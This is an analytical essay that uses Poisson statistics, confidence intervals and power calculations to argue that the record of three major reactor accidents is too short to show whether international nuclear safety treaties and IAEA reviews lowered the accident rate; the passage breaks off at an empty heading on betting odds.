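# Why reactor accident counts cannot show whether international nuclear safety regimes worked

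## Reactor accidents, the international safety regime and the question of its effect

The international nuclear safety regime is the body of standards, conventions, reporting systems and peer reviews through which states try to influence the safety of one another's nuclear power plants. Most of it operates through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna founded in 1957. Civil power reactors have had three major accidents: Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). Major accidents have been rare, but judging whether the regime made them rarer requires some background on how reactors fail and what states are expected to do under the regime.

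### How a reactor core fails

A power reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms, mostly uranium, in its core. In most designs, the core is an array of thin metal tubes filled with ceramic fuel pellets. Water usually carries the heat away and makes steam to drive a turbine. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1 per cent an hour later and about half a per cent after a day. In a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

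A reactor needs cooling long after it is shut down. This usually requires pumps, which need power. If cooling fails, the water around the fuel boils down and the exposed fuel heats up. The metal tubes that hold the fuel then react with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat, and the tubes begin to fail. If nobody restores cooling, the fuel eventually melts.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines core damage as a state in which the fuel releases radioactive material that could significantly affect public health if it reached the environment. Core melt is the more severe state in which fuel turns liquid. At Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between the first damage and the first melting. Many risk models ignore the difference because analysts assume that a damaged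 core will probably melt before anyone can stop it. Analysts have also used different thresholds for core damage. For one common reactor type, a large US study set the threshold at the moment the water level falls to the top of the fuel.

A reactor core can melt without releasing much radioactive material to the public, because the material has to escape from the reactor vessel and then from the containment, the strong sealed building that surrounds most reactors. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review for 1986* (1987) described Chernobyl as the only nuclear power plant accident up to then with a significant release beyond the plant boundary, although much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted seven years earlier. Counts of core damage accidents, core melts and large releases can therefore all differ for the same history.

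### The three major accidents

The usual measure of severity is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. It dates from 1990, so the ratings for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are retrospective. On the scale, "major accident" means level 7 only, but writers on reactor safety commonly group Three Mile Island with Chernobyl and Fukushima.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The accident involved one reactor and is rated level 5 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale.

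Chernobyl's Unit 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether the turbine, as it slowed after a shutdown, could supply electricity until the backup generators took over. Smale (1986), reporting from Moscow for the Associated Press, relayed the early Soviet explanation that a badly prepared experiment had caused the accident. Later investigations gave more weight to the reactor's design. At low power, a loss of cooling water in this type of reactor sped up the chain reaction, and the control rods at first added to the surge. Decay heat played no part in starting the accident, which involved one reactor and is rated level 7.

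On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. Units 1, 2 and 3, which had been running until the earthquake, lost cooling over the following hours and days, and fuel melted in all three. The accident is rated level 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Most writers count it as one accident because one tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting damaged reactors instead would raise the total for the whole record from three to five.

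### What the regime asks of states

The regime grew in pieces, several of them in reaction to an accident. In order of date, the main parts are these:

- 1958 onwards, IAEA safety standards: states apply them through their own national rules on the siting, design, operation and regulation of plants.
- 1983 onwards, Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions: a state invites foreign experts to inspect how a plant is run, and responds to their recommendations.
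- 1986, Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident: a state promptly tells others about an accident that may send radioactive material across a border, with its nature, time and place.
- 1986, Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency: a state that receives a request for help decides promptly whether it can give it, and on what terms.
- 1994, in force from 24 October 1996, Convention on Nuclear Safety: a state maintains safety laws and a competent regulator, assesses its plants throughout their lives, and reports on all this to the other parties.
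- 2006 onwards, Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions: a state invites foreign regulators to examine its own regulator against the IAEA standards.
- 2011, IAEA Action Plan on Nuclear Safety: states reassess their plants against extreme natural hazards and volunteer regularly for review missions.
- 2015, Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety: states design new plants to prevent accidents and avoid large releases, and periodically reassess older plants and make reasonably practicable improvements.

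Only the three conventions legally bind states. IAEA (2022) explained that the safety standards bind the Agency's own operations, while states can choose to apply them. Missions take place at a government's invitation. The Action Plan and the Vienna Declaration are political commitments.

Even the Convention on Nuclear Safety binds rather loosely. It has no provisions for verification, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks. Parties must submit reports and let the other parties question them. If a party cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to close it as soon as practicable, but it may take into account its energy needs and the social and economic effects. In 2011 Russia wanted to make the IAEA standards mandatory. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on the design and construction of plants, but the conference that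 met in February 2015 to consider it adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration instead. The European Union is a partial exception, since a 2009 directive made the Convention's obligations mandatory for plants in its member states.

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their tenth review meeting in Vienna in April 2026. According to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026), it then had 98 parties, 37 of them with power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut. Eighty-seven attended. Thirteen parties, none with a nuclear power plant, filed no national report. Before the meeting the parties sent one another 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. The meeting reaffirmed the Vienna Declaration and set the next review for April 2029. One party said that it could only partly fulfil its safety obligations because it had lost control of a plant through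 armed conflict. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government made the same point about Ukraine and blamed Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant.

Almost every state with operating reactors has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with members when measuring its effect. Iran, which has run a power reactor at Bushehr since 2011, is not listed among the parties. States joined at different times, however. The Convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states with a reactor that had started up. IAEA records show that the seventeenth of those states ratified in July 1996 and was the twenty-fifth state overall to do so. India did not ratify until 2005.

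The regime therefore has no single start date. The standards and the first plant missions came before Chernobyl. April 1986 is a reasonable dividing line for studying everything that followed that accident, and October 1996 for studying the Convention.

### Reactor-years

Accident counts mean little without a measure of how long the reactors operated. The usual unit is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Ten reactors running for ten years and a hundred running for one year both add up to 100 reactor-years. The IAEA counts from the date a plant first connects to the electricity grid and excludes long-term shutdowns, but it includes stops for ordinary refuelling.

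On 17 January 2026 the IAEA reactor database listed 415 operating power reactors and 20,551 reactor-years of cumulative experience. That experience grows by slightly more than 400 reactor-years annually. By July the IAEA's *Age Distribution* page listed 417 operating reactors.

| Date | Event | Cumulative reactor-years | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | Chernobyl accident | about 3,950 | |
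| 24 October 1996 | Convention on Nuclear Safety in force | about 8,050 | about 4,100 |
| 11 March 2011 | Fukushima Daiichi accident | about 14,440 | about 6,390 |
| 17 January 2026 | Date of the IAEA total | 20,551 | about 6,110 |

The first three totals are estimates because the published figures are for the ends of years. For Chernobyl, White (1986), in *PRIS*, gave 3,825 reactor-years at the end of 1985, and the IAEA's safety review for 1986 gave 4,210 at the end of 1986. The accident happened just under a third of the way through that year. An IAEA statement to the United Nations General Assembly that autumn used a round figure of about 4,000. For October 1996, the estimate starts from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Status in 1996* (1997), which gave just over 8,135 reactor-years and 442 reactors at the end of that year. Those reactors added about 1.2 reactor-years a day, so the total 68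 days earlier was about 8,050. For March 2011, the estimate starts from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011), which gave 14,353 reactor-years and 441 reactors at the end of 2010.

These series do not match exactly. The published total rose by about 3,925 reactor-years between the end of 1986 and the end of 1996, but 397 reactors were already operating at the start of that decade, and that number running throughout would have added 3,970. A change in the counting rules or later corrections to the data would explain the difference. The mismatch is probably a few per cent, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having only three accidents.

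About four-fifths of all power reactor operation has taken place since Chernobyl, and about three-fifths since the Convention took effect, so most of it has been under some version of the regime.

### What it would mean for the regime to have worked

Write *r*₁ for the rate of major accidents per reactor-year with the regime in place. Write *r*₀ for the rate that the same reactors would have had over the same years if the regime had not existed. The effect of the regime is the difference between them:

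effect = *r*₁ − *r*₀

A negative number means that the regime made reactors safer. But history provides evidence only about *r*₁, because nobody can observe *r*₀, the counterfactual rate.

Since October 1996, reactors have run for about 12,500 reactor-years and had one major accident, Fukushima Daiichi. The Convention prevented two accidents if there would have been three without it, and none if there would have been one anyway. If reporting duties drew regulators away from more useful work, there might even have been no accidents without the Convention. The observed record is the same in all three cases. Because of chance, a single accident also gives only a very rough estimate even of *r*₁.

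The accident rate from before the regime can be used in place of *r*₀ only if nothing else that affects safety changed in the meantime, and a great deal did. Newer designs replaced some of the older ones, and national regulators rewrote their rules after Three Mile Island. Plant operators set up their own peer reviews through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989. Some of this would surely have happened without any treaty. How much depends partly on what "without the regime" means. It could mean a world without the 1994 Convention but with the IAEA and its standards, which is fairly easy to imagine. It could also mean a world with no international cooperation on reactor safety at all, which is much further from ours, and the regime's effect relative to that world could be far larger.

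Discussions of the accident record often merge three questions: how high the accident rate is, whether it has fallen, and whether the regime made it fall. An answer to one does not settle the others. The rate over the whole record is roughly one major accident per 6,900 reactor-years. Even if that is low, it may always have been low. If the rate did fall, it could have fallen because old reactors closed. The regime could also have worked without the rate falling, if ageing plants and inexperienced new operators would otherwise have pushed it up.

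Each question also needs more evidence than the last. Estimating the accident rate requires a count of accidents and a total of reactor-years. Showing that the rate fell requires at least two periods, with enough accidents across them to distinguish a real change from chance. Crediting the regime with the fall also requires a way to estimate *r*₀.

*The Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024), an IAEA article for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, credits the Convention with helping to bring about significant improvements in regulation, operational safety and emergency preparedness. This causal claim may well be right, but the article does not estimate what states would have done without the Convention.

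## How often reactor cores have melted, and how uncertain the figure is

The simplest estimate of an accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the total time reactors have operated. Three major accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years give a rate of about 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. With slightly different luck, the same reactors could have had two accidents or four, which would change the estimate by a third. Analysts also disagree about which accidents to count.

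### The estimator and the Poisson model

Some notation:

- *N* is the number of accidents that happened.
- *T* is the total operating time in reactor-years.
- λ (lambda) is the true accident rate per reactor-year, which nobody can observe directly.

The estimate of λ is *N*/*T*. Judging how far chance could have pushed this estimate from the truth requires a model of how accidents arise. Analysts usually choose the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently of one another. It gives the probability of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years as

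P(*n*) = (λ*T*)ⁿ × e^(−λ*T*) / *n*!

Here λ*T* is the expected number of accidents, e is the constant 2.718..., and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* (with 0! equal to 1).

If the true rate were 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, 20,000 reactor-years would produce three accidents on average. The chance of exactly three would be only about 22 per cent. The chance of none would be 5 per cent, and the chance of six or more about 8 per cent. The same reactors, run with the same care, could easily have had one accident or five.

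Siu and colleagues point out that most gaps between Poisson events are shorter than the average gap, so accidents can seem to cluster even when they are unrelated. With 415 reactors and a rate of 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the average gap would be about 16 years, but 37 per cent of gaps would be longer.

### The interval around three accidents

A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the record reasonably well. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) explains how to build an exact 95 per cent interval from the Poisson formula. The lower limit is the expected number of accidents at which a count of *N* or more would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. The upper limit is the expected number at which a count of *N* or fewer would have that probability. For three accidents, these limits are 0.619 and 8.767. Dividing them by 20,000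 reactor-years gives an interval of about 0.3 to 4.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. It is called a 95 per cent interval because, if history could run many times over, at least 95 per cent of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

The IAEA total of 20,551 reactor-years, from January 2026, gives a rate of 1.46 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The exact interval is 0.30 to 4.27 per 10,000, or one accident per 33,000 reactor-years at the low end and one per 2,300 at the high end. With the 417 reactors the IAEA listed in July, the total will reach about 20,900 by early December 2026, which lowers the estimate to 1.43. A year without an accident hardly changes the estimate, but one more accident would raise it by a third.

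The date of an estimate therefore matters. The estimate was 1.4 per 10,000 the day before the Fukushima accident and 2.1 per 10,000 (3 in about 14,440) on the day of the accident. When an accident prompts the calculation, *N*/*T* is too high on average. If the count stops at that accident, (*N* − 1)/*T* corrects for this. Most published estimates date from the two years after Fukushima, so they probably tend to be too high for this reason alone.

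Siu and colleagues express the uncertainty in a different way, with a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a prior, meaning a spread of plausible rates before anyone looks at the accidents, and then updates it with the record. If α and β describe the prior, the updated average is

(*N* + α) / (*T* + β)

so α works like extra accidents and β like extra reactor-years. For six core damage events in 15,182 reactor-years worldwide, they put 90 per cent of the probability between about 2 and 7 per 10,000. For the United States alone, with Three Mile Island as the only event in 3,839 reactor-years, the range is far wider, from about 0.1 to 8.

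They warn that standard priors suit cases with more data than three accidents provide. Setting α and β to zero gives the same 1.46 per 10,000 as before. Another standard choice, with α at 0.5 and β at zero, gives 1.70. A weak prior centred on 0.5 per 10,000, roughly the average that US plant operators have calculated in recent years, gives 1.15. Reasonable people could hold any of these priors, but the resulting estimates differ by much less than the width of the interval.

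### How the published estimates differ

After Fukushima, several analysts estimated the accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by reactor-years. Siu and colleagues compared five sets of these estimates, which range from about 1 to 20 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Two came from Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, in 2011 and 2012. The other three, all from 2012, came from Gallucci, Kaiser, and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence.

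These estimates are now historical because reactors have since run for about 6,000 more reactor-years without another core melt. A later count by Visualizing Energy, a university-based research and communication group, found ten core damage events in 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021. Where the original estimate was a simple worldwide ratio, the last column of the table divides its number of events by the total reactor-years up to January 2026.

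| Estimate | Events counted | Fukushima counted as | Reactor-years | Published rate per 10,000 reactor-years | Same events over 20,551 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran 2011, all power reactors | 11 | three | 14,400 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Cochran 2011, one family of boiling water reactors | 3 | three | 1,900 | 20 | – |
| Cochran 2012 | 6 | three | 15,400 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Gallucci 2012 | 6, plus data on near-accidents | three | 14,000 | 1 (US inland sites), 3 (coastal sites worldwide) | – |
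| Kaiser 2012 | 3 | one | about 14,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues 2012 | 4 | three | 14,500 | 2, adjusted down from 3 | 1.9 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | one | 14,766 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | one | 19,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent interval from one in 13,548 to one in 1,442. Kaiser's interval was 0.44 to 6.2 per 10,000 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues inferred the Cochran 2012 figure from Cochran's data by leaving out the events marked there as questionable.

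Over the same number of reactor-years, the estimates in the last column range from 1.5 to 5.4, less than a factor of four. The interval around a count of three accidents spans a factor of 14. Chance therefore adds more uncertainty than the disagreement over which accidents to count.

Lists of the same length can also contain different accidents. Lelieveld and colleagues counted only events at level 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which gave them four, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors. Rose and Sweeting's four are Chernobyl, Fukushima as a single accident, Three Mile Island, and a 1967 melt in Scotland. The first list gives a rate of major radioactive releases and the second a rate of core melts, so their near-identical results are a coincidence.

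### The disputed core melts

Nobody disputes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. The disagreement is over smaller and mostly older events:

- Sodium Reactor Experiment, California, 1959: some of the fuel melted in a small experimental reactor that had supplied electricity to the grid.
- Fermi 1, Michigan, 1966: a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted in a demonstration breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses.
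- Chapelcross 2, Scotland, 1967: fuel melted in a single channel of a gas-cooled reactor.
- Lucens, Switzerland, 1969: fuel overheated and a pressure tube burst in a small experimental reactor built in a cavern.
- Saint-Laurent A1 and A2, France, 1969 and 1980: about 50 kilograms of uranium melted in the first accident and about 20 in the second.
- Greifswald 5, East Germany, 1989: fuel overheated during the trial running of a new reactor.

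Cochran's 2011 list has all of these except Lucens. Six events remain in the 2012 figure: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting instead left out Fermi 1, because it was experimental, and kept Chapelcross, which they list under the nearby town of Dumfries. Their list of core melts includes neither Saint-Laurent accident.

#### Prototypes and experimental reactors

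The argument for leaving out prototypes is that their record is a poor guide to the reactors that now supply electricity. Sodium cooled both the Californian reactor and Fermi 1, whereas water cools nearly all of today's reactors. Visualizing Energy cautions that most core damage events happened early in the industry's history and many happened at experimental reactors, so the rate depends heavily on the years an analyst chooses. Four of the eight pre-Fukushima events on Cochran's list had happened by the end of 1969.

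Any rule for which reactors to include should apply to both accidents and operating time. The IAEA database, the usual source for reactor-years, includes Fermi 1 and Lucens but not the Sodium Reactor Experiment. Dividing Cochran's eleven events by the IAEA total therefore includes the Sodium Reactor Experiment's accident but not its operating time. Estimates that leave out the Lucens accident but keep the reactor's operating time make the reverse mistake. These reactors ran so briefly that their operating time barely affects the estimate, but adding or dropping a single accident changes it considerably.

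The count also depends on whether it includes military reactors. Rose and Sweeting excluded the 1957 fire at Windscale in England because that reactor only made material for weapons. They included Chapelcross, which also made plutonium for weapons, because it supplied electricity. Cochran counted only reactors that had been connected to the grid. According to Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, this excluded the fatal 1961 accident at SL-1, a research reactor in Idaho.

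#### Partial melts

Partial melts are hard to count. Some fuel melted in both accidents at Saint-Laurent, so a literal count of core melts should include them. But 20 kilograms is very little compared with Three Mile Island, where about half the core melted. Gallucci counted accidents at level 4 or above on the international scale, which included the 1980 Saint-Laurent accident, while Kaiser started at level 5 and counted only the three major accidents.

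Counts of core melts can easily mix definitions. Lévêque, a French economist, defines a major accident as a core melt rated level 5 or above, then adopts Cochran's count of eight such accidents before Fukushima. The eight include the 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent, which Gallucci's list includes only under the lower threshold. Only two accidents at power reactors before 2011 meet the level 5 definition.

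#### Gaps in the records

The records are patchy. Rose and Sweeting (2016) explain in *How safe is nuclear power?* that the IAEA has no public list of nuclear accidents, so they relied on lists compiled by the *Guardian* and by Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher. Even a well-studied accident can leave gaps. Half a century after the Californian accident, Cochran (2009) doubted in *Sodium Reactor Experiment Fuel Meltdown* that anyone had read all the documents on it. A small melt in a country that published little could be missing from every list. An accident on the scale of the three major ones would be much harder to miss, which is a good reason to prefer the short list when comparing periods or countries.

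### One accident or three at Fukushima

The Poisson model assumes that accidents are independent, but the three melts at Fukushima Daiichi all followed from the same earthquake and tsunami.

The three melts were far from independent. At 1.46 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance that a given reactor melts in a given week is about 3 in a million. If the reactors were independent, the chance that three particular reactors would all melt in the same week would be about 2 in 100 million billion. The melts happened together because they had a common cause, the tsunami. Once it had flooded the site, a melt at one reactor made melts at its neighbours far more likely.

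Counting five damaged reactors instead of three accidents raises the rate from 1.46 to 2.43 per 10,000. Treating the five as independent also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the two extra melts added very little information about how often disasters strike nuclear plants. The exact interval becomes 0.79 to 5.68, with an upper limit only about 7 times the lower one, compared with 14 times for three accidents.

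To estimate the rate at which cores melt, rather than the rate of accidents, we can multiply the interval for accidents by the average number of cores melted in each. The three accidents melted five cores, an average of 1.67, which gives about 0.5 to 7.1 melted cores per 10,000 reactor-years. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the average as certain when it comes from only three cases. A proper interval for melted cores is therefore wider than the naive one at both ends.

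This problem is worst for the highest figure in the table, Cochran's 2011 estimate of 20 per 10,000. The estimate covers boiling water reactors with two early types of containment, Mark I and Mark II, and the same tsunami caused all three of the events it counts. Counting them as one accident in 1,900 reactor-years gives about 5 per 10,000, with an exact interval from 0.13 to 29. If the accident is why this type of reactor was singled out, the estimate is also biased upward, because any group chosen for having had an accident will appear dangerous.

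It would also be an exaggeration to call the three melts fully dependent. Units 5 and 6, on the same site, had fuel in their cores but were shut down for inspection when the same tsunami hit them. Their fuel did not melt, partly because one diesel generator at Unit 6 kept working. The tsunami therefore did not make a melt inevitable at every reactor it reached, so the three melts provide somewhat more information than one would, though it is hard to say how much more. For estimating the rate of accidents, it is better to count them as one. Kaiser counts them this way, as do Rose and Sweeting.

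### Whether one rate can describe all reactors

Siu and colleagues object more fundamentally that dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes exchangeability, meaning that every reactor in the sample has the same accident rate in every year. Reactors differ in their cooling systems, equipment layout, number of backup generators, and exposure to floods and earthquakes. Among US boiling water reactors alone, calculated core damage frequencies differ by a factor of about 20. Operators also alter plants over time in response to accidents and to studies of hypothetical accidents.

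The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has relied on this argument. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio applied to renew its licence, a member of the public complained that the operator had not based its core damage frequency on direct experience. The Commission's staff replied in 2015 that global counts do not account for differences in design, procedures and regulation, or for the lessons of past accidents, and they wanted an analysis specific to the site.

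The staff were surely right about decisions for a single plant. Siu and colleagues go further and write that past accidents can inform judgments about a group's future only if its plants are exchangeable. This is mostly fair for forecasts, but estimating the historical average requires a weaker assumption. If each reactor has its own accident rate, the expected number of accidents is the sum of the expected numbers for the individual reactors. As Rose and Sweeting note, the total still follows a Poisson distribution provided the accidents are independent. *N*/*T* then estimates the average rate, with each reactor weighted by how long it ran.

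An average of this kind can be accurate without matching the rate at any actual reactor. For example, if 100 poor reactors each had an accident once in 1,000 years and 300 good ones each had an accident once in 100,000 years, the average would be about 2.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. That is nearly four times too low for the poor reactors and 26 times too high for the good ones. Closing the poor reactors would lower the average to 0.1 without any plant having been improved.

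Rose and Sweeting also use their rate to project future core melts, which assumes that future reactors will resemble past ones. They expect about three core melts in 25 years in a world with 443 reactors, with an interval of 0.82 to 7.7. The interval covers uncertainty about the expected number, but not random variation in how many melts actually occur. If the expected number were three, there would be a 5 per cent chance of no core melt in those 25 years.

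Even critics of the industry accept that some reactors are riskier than others. In April 2011 testimony to a U.S. Senate committee (*Senate Hearing 112-909*), Cochran argued that cores had melted far more often worldwide than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers safe. He added that the next disaster was more likely to happen abroad than in the United States, partly because of differences in safety culture and regulation. If so, the worldwide rate of core melts cannot be assumed to match the American rate.

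### The count as a check on calculated risk

The best defence of the crude count is that it does not depend on the engineering models used to calculate accident frequencies. If an analyst overlooks a way for a reactor to fail, the model will omit it, but an accident of that kind will still enter the count. Siu and colleagues accept that global counts offer an independent perspective, and write that a large gap between counted and calculated rates can usefully prompt modellers to re-examine their methods.

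The check can catch large errors. The first big US study, published in 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at one per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about one core melt would be expected in 20,551 reactor-years, and the probability of three or more would be about 9 per cent, which is unlucky but not remarkable. Lévêque reports that later studies by EDF, the French state electricity company, estimated a chance ten times lower for its own reactors. If all the world's reactors had been that safe, the probability of three or more core melts would be about 1 in 6,000, which makes luck a poor explanation for the actual record. Either reactors elsewhere were much worse than the French ones, or the French studies omitted something important, or both. The studies did leave out earthquakes and floods.

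The count cannot settle smaller disagreements between observed and calculated rates, because the result can depend on whether one accident is included. Recent US calculations average about 0.5 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, a third of the observed worldwide rate for major accidents. The interval around three accidents starts at 0.30, so it includes the calculated figure. Adding Chapelcross in Scotland, where fuel in one channel melted in 1967, makes four accidents and raises the lower limit to 0.53, just enough to exclude the calculated figure. Cochran's eleven events, treated as independent, raise the lower limit to 2.7.

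## Whether accident counts can show that the rate fell

Since the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in October 1996, major accidents have happened at about a third of the earlier rate. There were two in the 8,050 reactor-years before that date (2.5 per 10,000) and one in the 12,500 since (0.8 per 10,000). With only three accidents in all, chance could easily have produced this difference.

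### The test for a change in rate

The standard test begins by assuming that the rate never changed. Any given accident is then equally likely to fall in any reactor-year, so its chance of falling after a certain date is the share of all reactor-years that came after that date. For the Convention, this share is

*q* = 12,501 / 20,551 = 0.608

If there were *N* accidents in total, the number that fell after the date follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin:

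P(*k* after) = *N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *k*)

The test never uses the accident rate itself, which is convenient because nobody knows it.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a record at least as favourable as the real one if the accident rate did not change. A record is at least that favourable if at most one of the three accidents falls after October 1996.

- None after: 0.392³ = 0.06
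- One after: 3 × 0.608 × 0.392² = 0.28

The p-value is therefore 0.34. If the accident rate were constant, a record this good or better would occur about one time in three. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a change as established. This test is one-sided, so it checks only for a fall, and it is the version most favorable to the regime.

The result would have been weak even if the Fukushima accident had never happened. With two accidents before the Convention and none after, the p-value would be 0.392², or 0.15. If each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima counts as an accident, the rates are almost identical, at 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years before the Convention and 2.4 after. The p-value is then 0.65, although the test assumes that accidents are independent, and those three were not.

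The best estimate is that the later rate was 0.32 times the earlier one, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.005 to 6.2. The record is therefore compatible with anything from a fall by a factor of 180 to a sixfold rise.

These results barely change when reactor-years are counted another way. The IAEA also publishes the number of reactors operating in each year since 1954. Adding those numbers gives about 8,130 reactor-years before the Convention instead of 8,050, and raises the p-value from 0.34 to 0.35.

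Waiting will not help much either. If the number of reactors stayed at the 417 that the IAEA listed in July 2026, the p-value would drop below 0.05 only after about 93 years without another major accident, counting from January 2026.

### Reforms that follow accidents

Dividing the record at Chernobyl is more promising. Reactors had accumulated about 3,950 reactor-years of operation by then and have accumulated about 16,600 since. Two of the three accidents fall in the first fifth of the record, and the p-value is 0.10.

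However, the test assumes that the dividing date is unrelated to when accidents happen. The reforms of 1986 came because of Chernobyl, so that accident would have counted as "before" whenever it happened. Bizet and Lévêque (2016) argue more generally, in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, that accidents are not independent of one another, because each one affects safety standards.

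The bias in the estimated rates can be large. Suppose the true accident rate never changes, and governments always bring in reforms straight after the second accident. Stopping a count at an accident makes the estimated rate too high on average. Here the count stops at the second accident, so the estimated rate before the reforms is on average twice the true rate. The estimated rate after the reforms is correct on average. Reforms that did nothing would therefore seem, on average, to have halved the accident rate.

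A simple correction is to leave out Chernobyl, the accident that prompted the reforms. That leaves one accident before it, Three Mile Island, and one after it, Fukushima, and the p-value rises to 0.35. The Convention was also a response to Chernobyl, though a slower one, so the same correction applies there.

| Dividing date | Accidents counted | Before | After | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
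| April 1986 (Chernobyl) | all three | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| April 1986 | Chernobyl left out | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| October 1996 (Convention) | all three | 2 | 1 | 0.34 |
| October 1996 | Chernobyl left out | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| March 2011 (Fukushima) | all three | 3 | 0 | 0.35 |
| March 2011 | Fukushima left out | 2 | 0 | 0.49 |

The correction may be too strict, because it ignores how early Chernobyl happened in the record. Under a constant rate, there was only a 19 per cent chance that it would happen so early. If the same reforms would have followed Chernobyl whenever it happened, its early date is evidence of a falling rate, and a p-value of 0.10 is fair. But governments seem more likely to act after a bad run of accidents, and Chernobyl came only seven years after Three Mile Island. When a bad run is partly bad luck, a better period will tend to follow whether or not the reforms work. The most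 reasonable p-value is probably between 0.10 and 0.35, and no value in that range would normally count as showing that the rate fell.

### How many accidents a test would need

A high p-value does not show that the rate stayed the same. The test may have had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, using a two-sided test, which can detect a rise as well as a fall.

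Suppose the accident rate fell from 2 to 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, and that the periods before and after the change contain equal numbers of reactor-years. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. If nothing changed, each accident has a 1/2 chance of falling in the later period. If the rate halved, the chance is 1/3.
2. With *N* accidents in total, the share falling in the later period varies by chance. Its standard deviation is 0.5/√*N* if nothing changed and 0.471/√*N* if the rate halved.
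3. The test detects a fall when the later share is below 0.5 − 1.96 × 0.5/√*N*.
4. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, this threshold has to be 0.84 standard deviations above 1/3, at 0.333 + 0.84 × 0.471/√*N*.
5. Setting the two expressions equal gives √*N* = 8.26, so *N* is about 68. About 45 of these accidents would fall in the earlier period and 23 in the later one.
6. At 2 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, 45 accidents take about 225,000 reactor-years. With 417 reactors, that is about 540 years for each period.

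A one-sided test needs less data, but it would still require about 36 accidents before and 18 after, with each period lasting about 430 years. All civil power reactors together have accumulated less than a tenth of the reactor-years that the two-sided test requires for each period.

A tenfold fall, from 2 to 0.2 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, is easier to detect. The shortcut above works badly for such small counts, but a direct calculation with the Poisson formula shows that detecting the fall would require about 11 accidents before it and one after. That would take about 55,000 reactor-years in each period, or 130 years at today's fleet size.

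The same method gives the power of the test with the actual periods. If the true rate before the Convention was 2 per 10,000, those 8,050 reactor-years would have produced 1.6 accidents on average. A one-sided test can reach the 5 per cent level only if there were at least four accidents before the Convention, because three before and none after gives a p-value of 0.06. The chance of four or more was about 8 per cent, so the test would have had only that chance of detecting a fall by now if the Convention had ended major accidents completely. The chance was about 7 per cent for a tenfold fall and about 3 per cent for a halving.

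More accidents would give the test more power, but governments would change the rules or close the plants long before 417 reactors had the dozens of core melts it needs. The test also takes longer as reactors become safer. If the initial rate is 1 per 10,000 instead of 2 per 10,000, every waiting time above doubles. Rose and Sweeting similarly judged their own list of four core melts too short to test whether operators had learned from experience.

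### The evidence as betting odds

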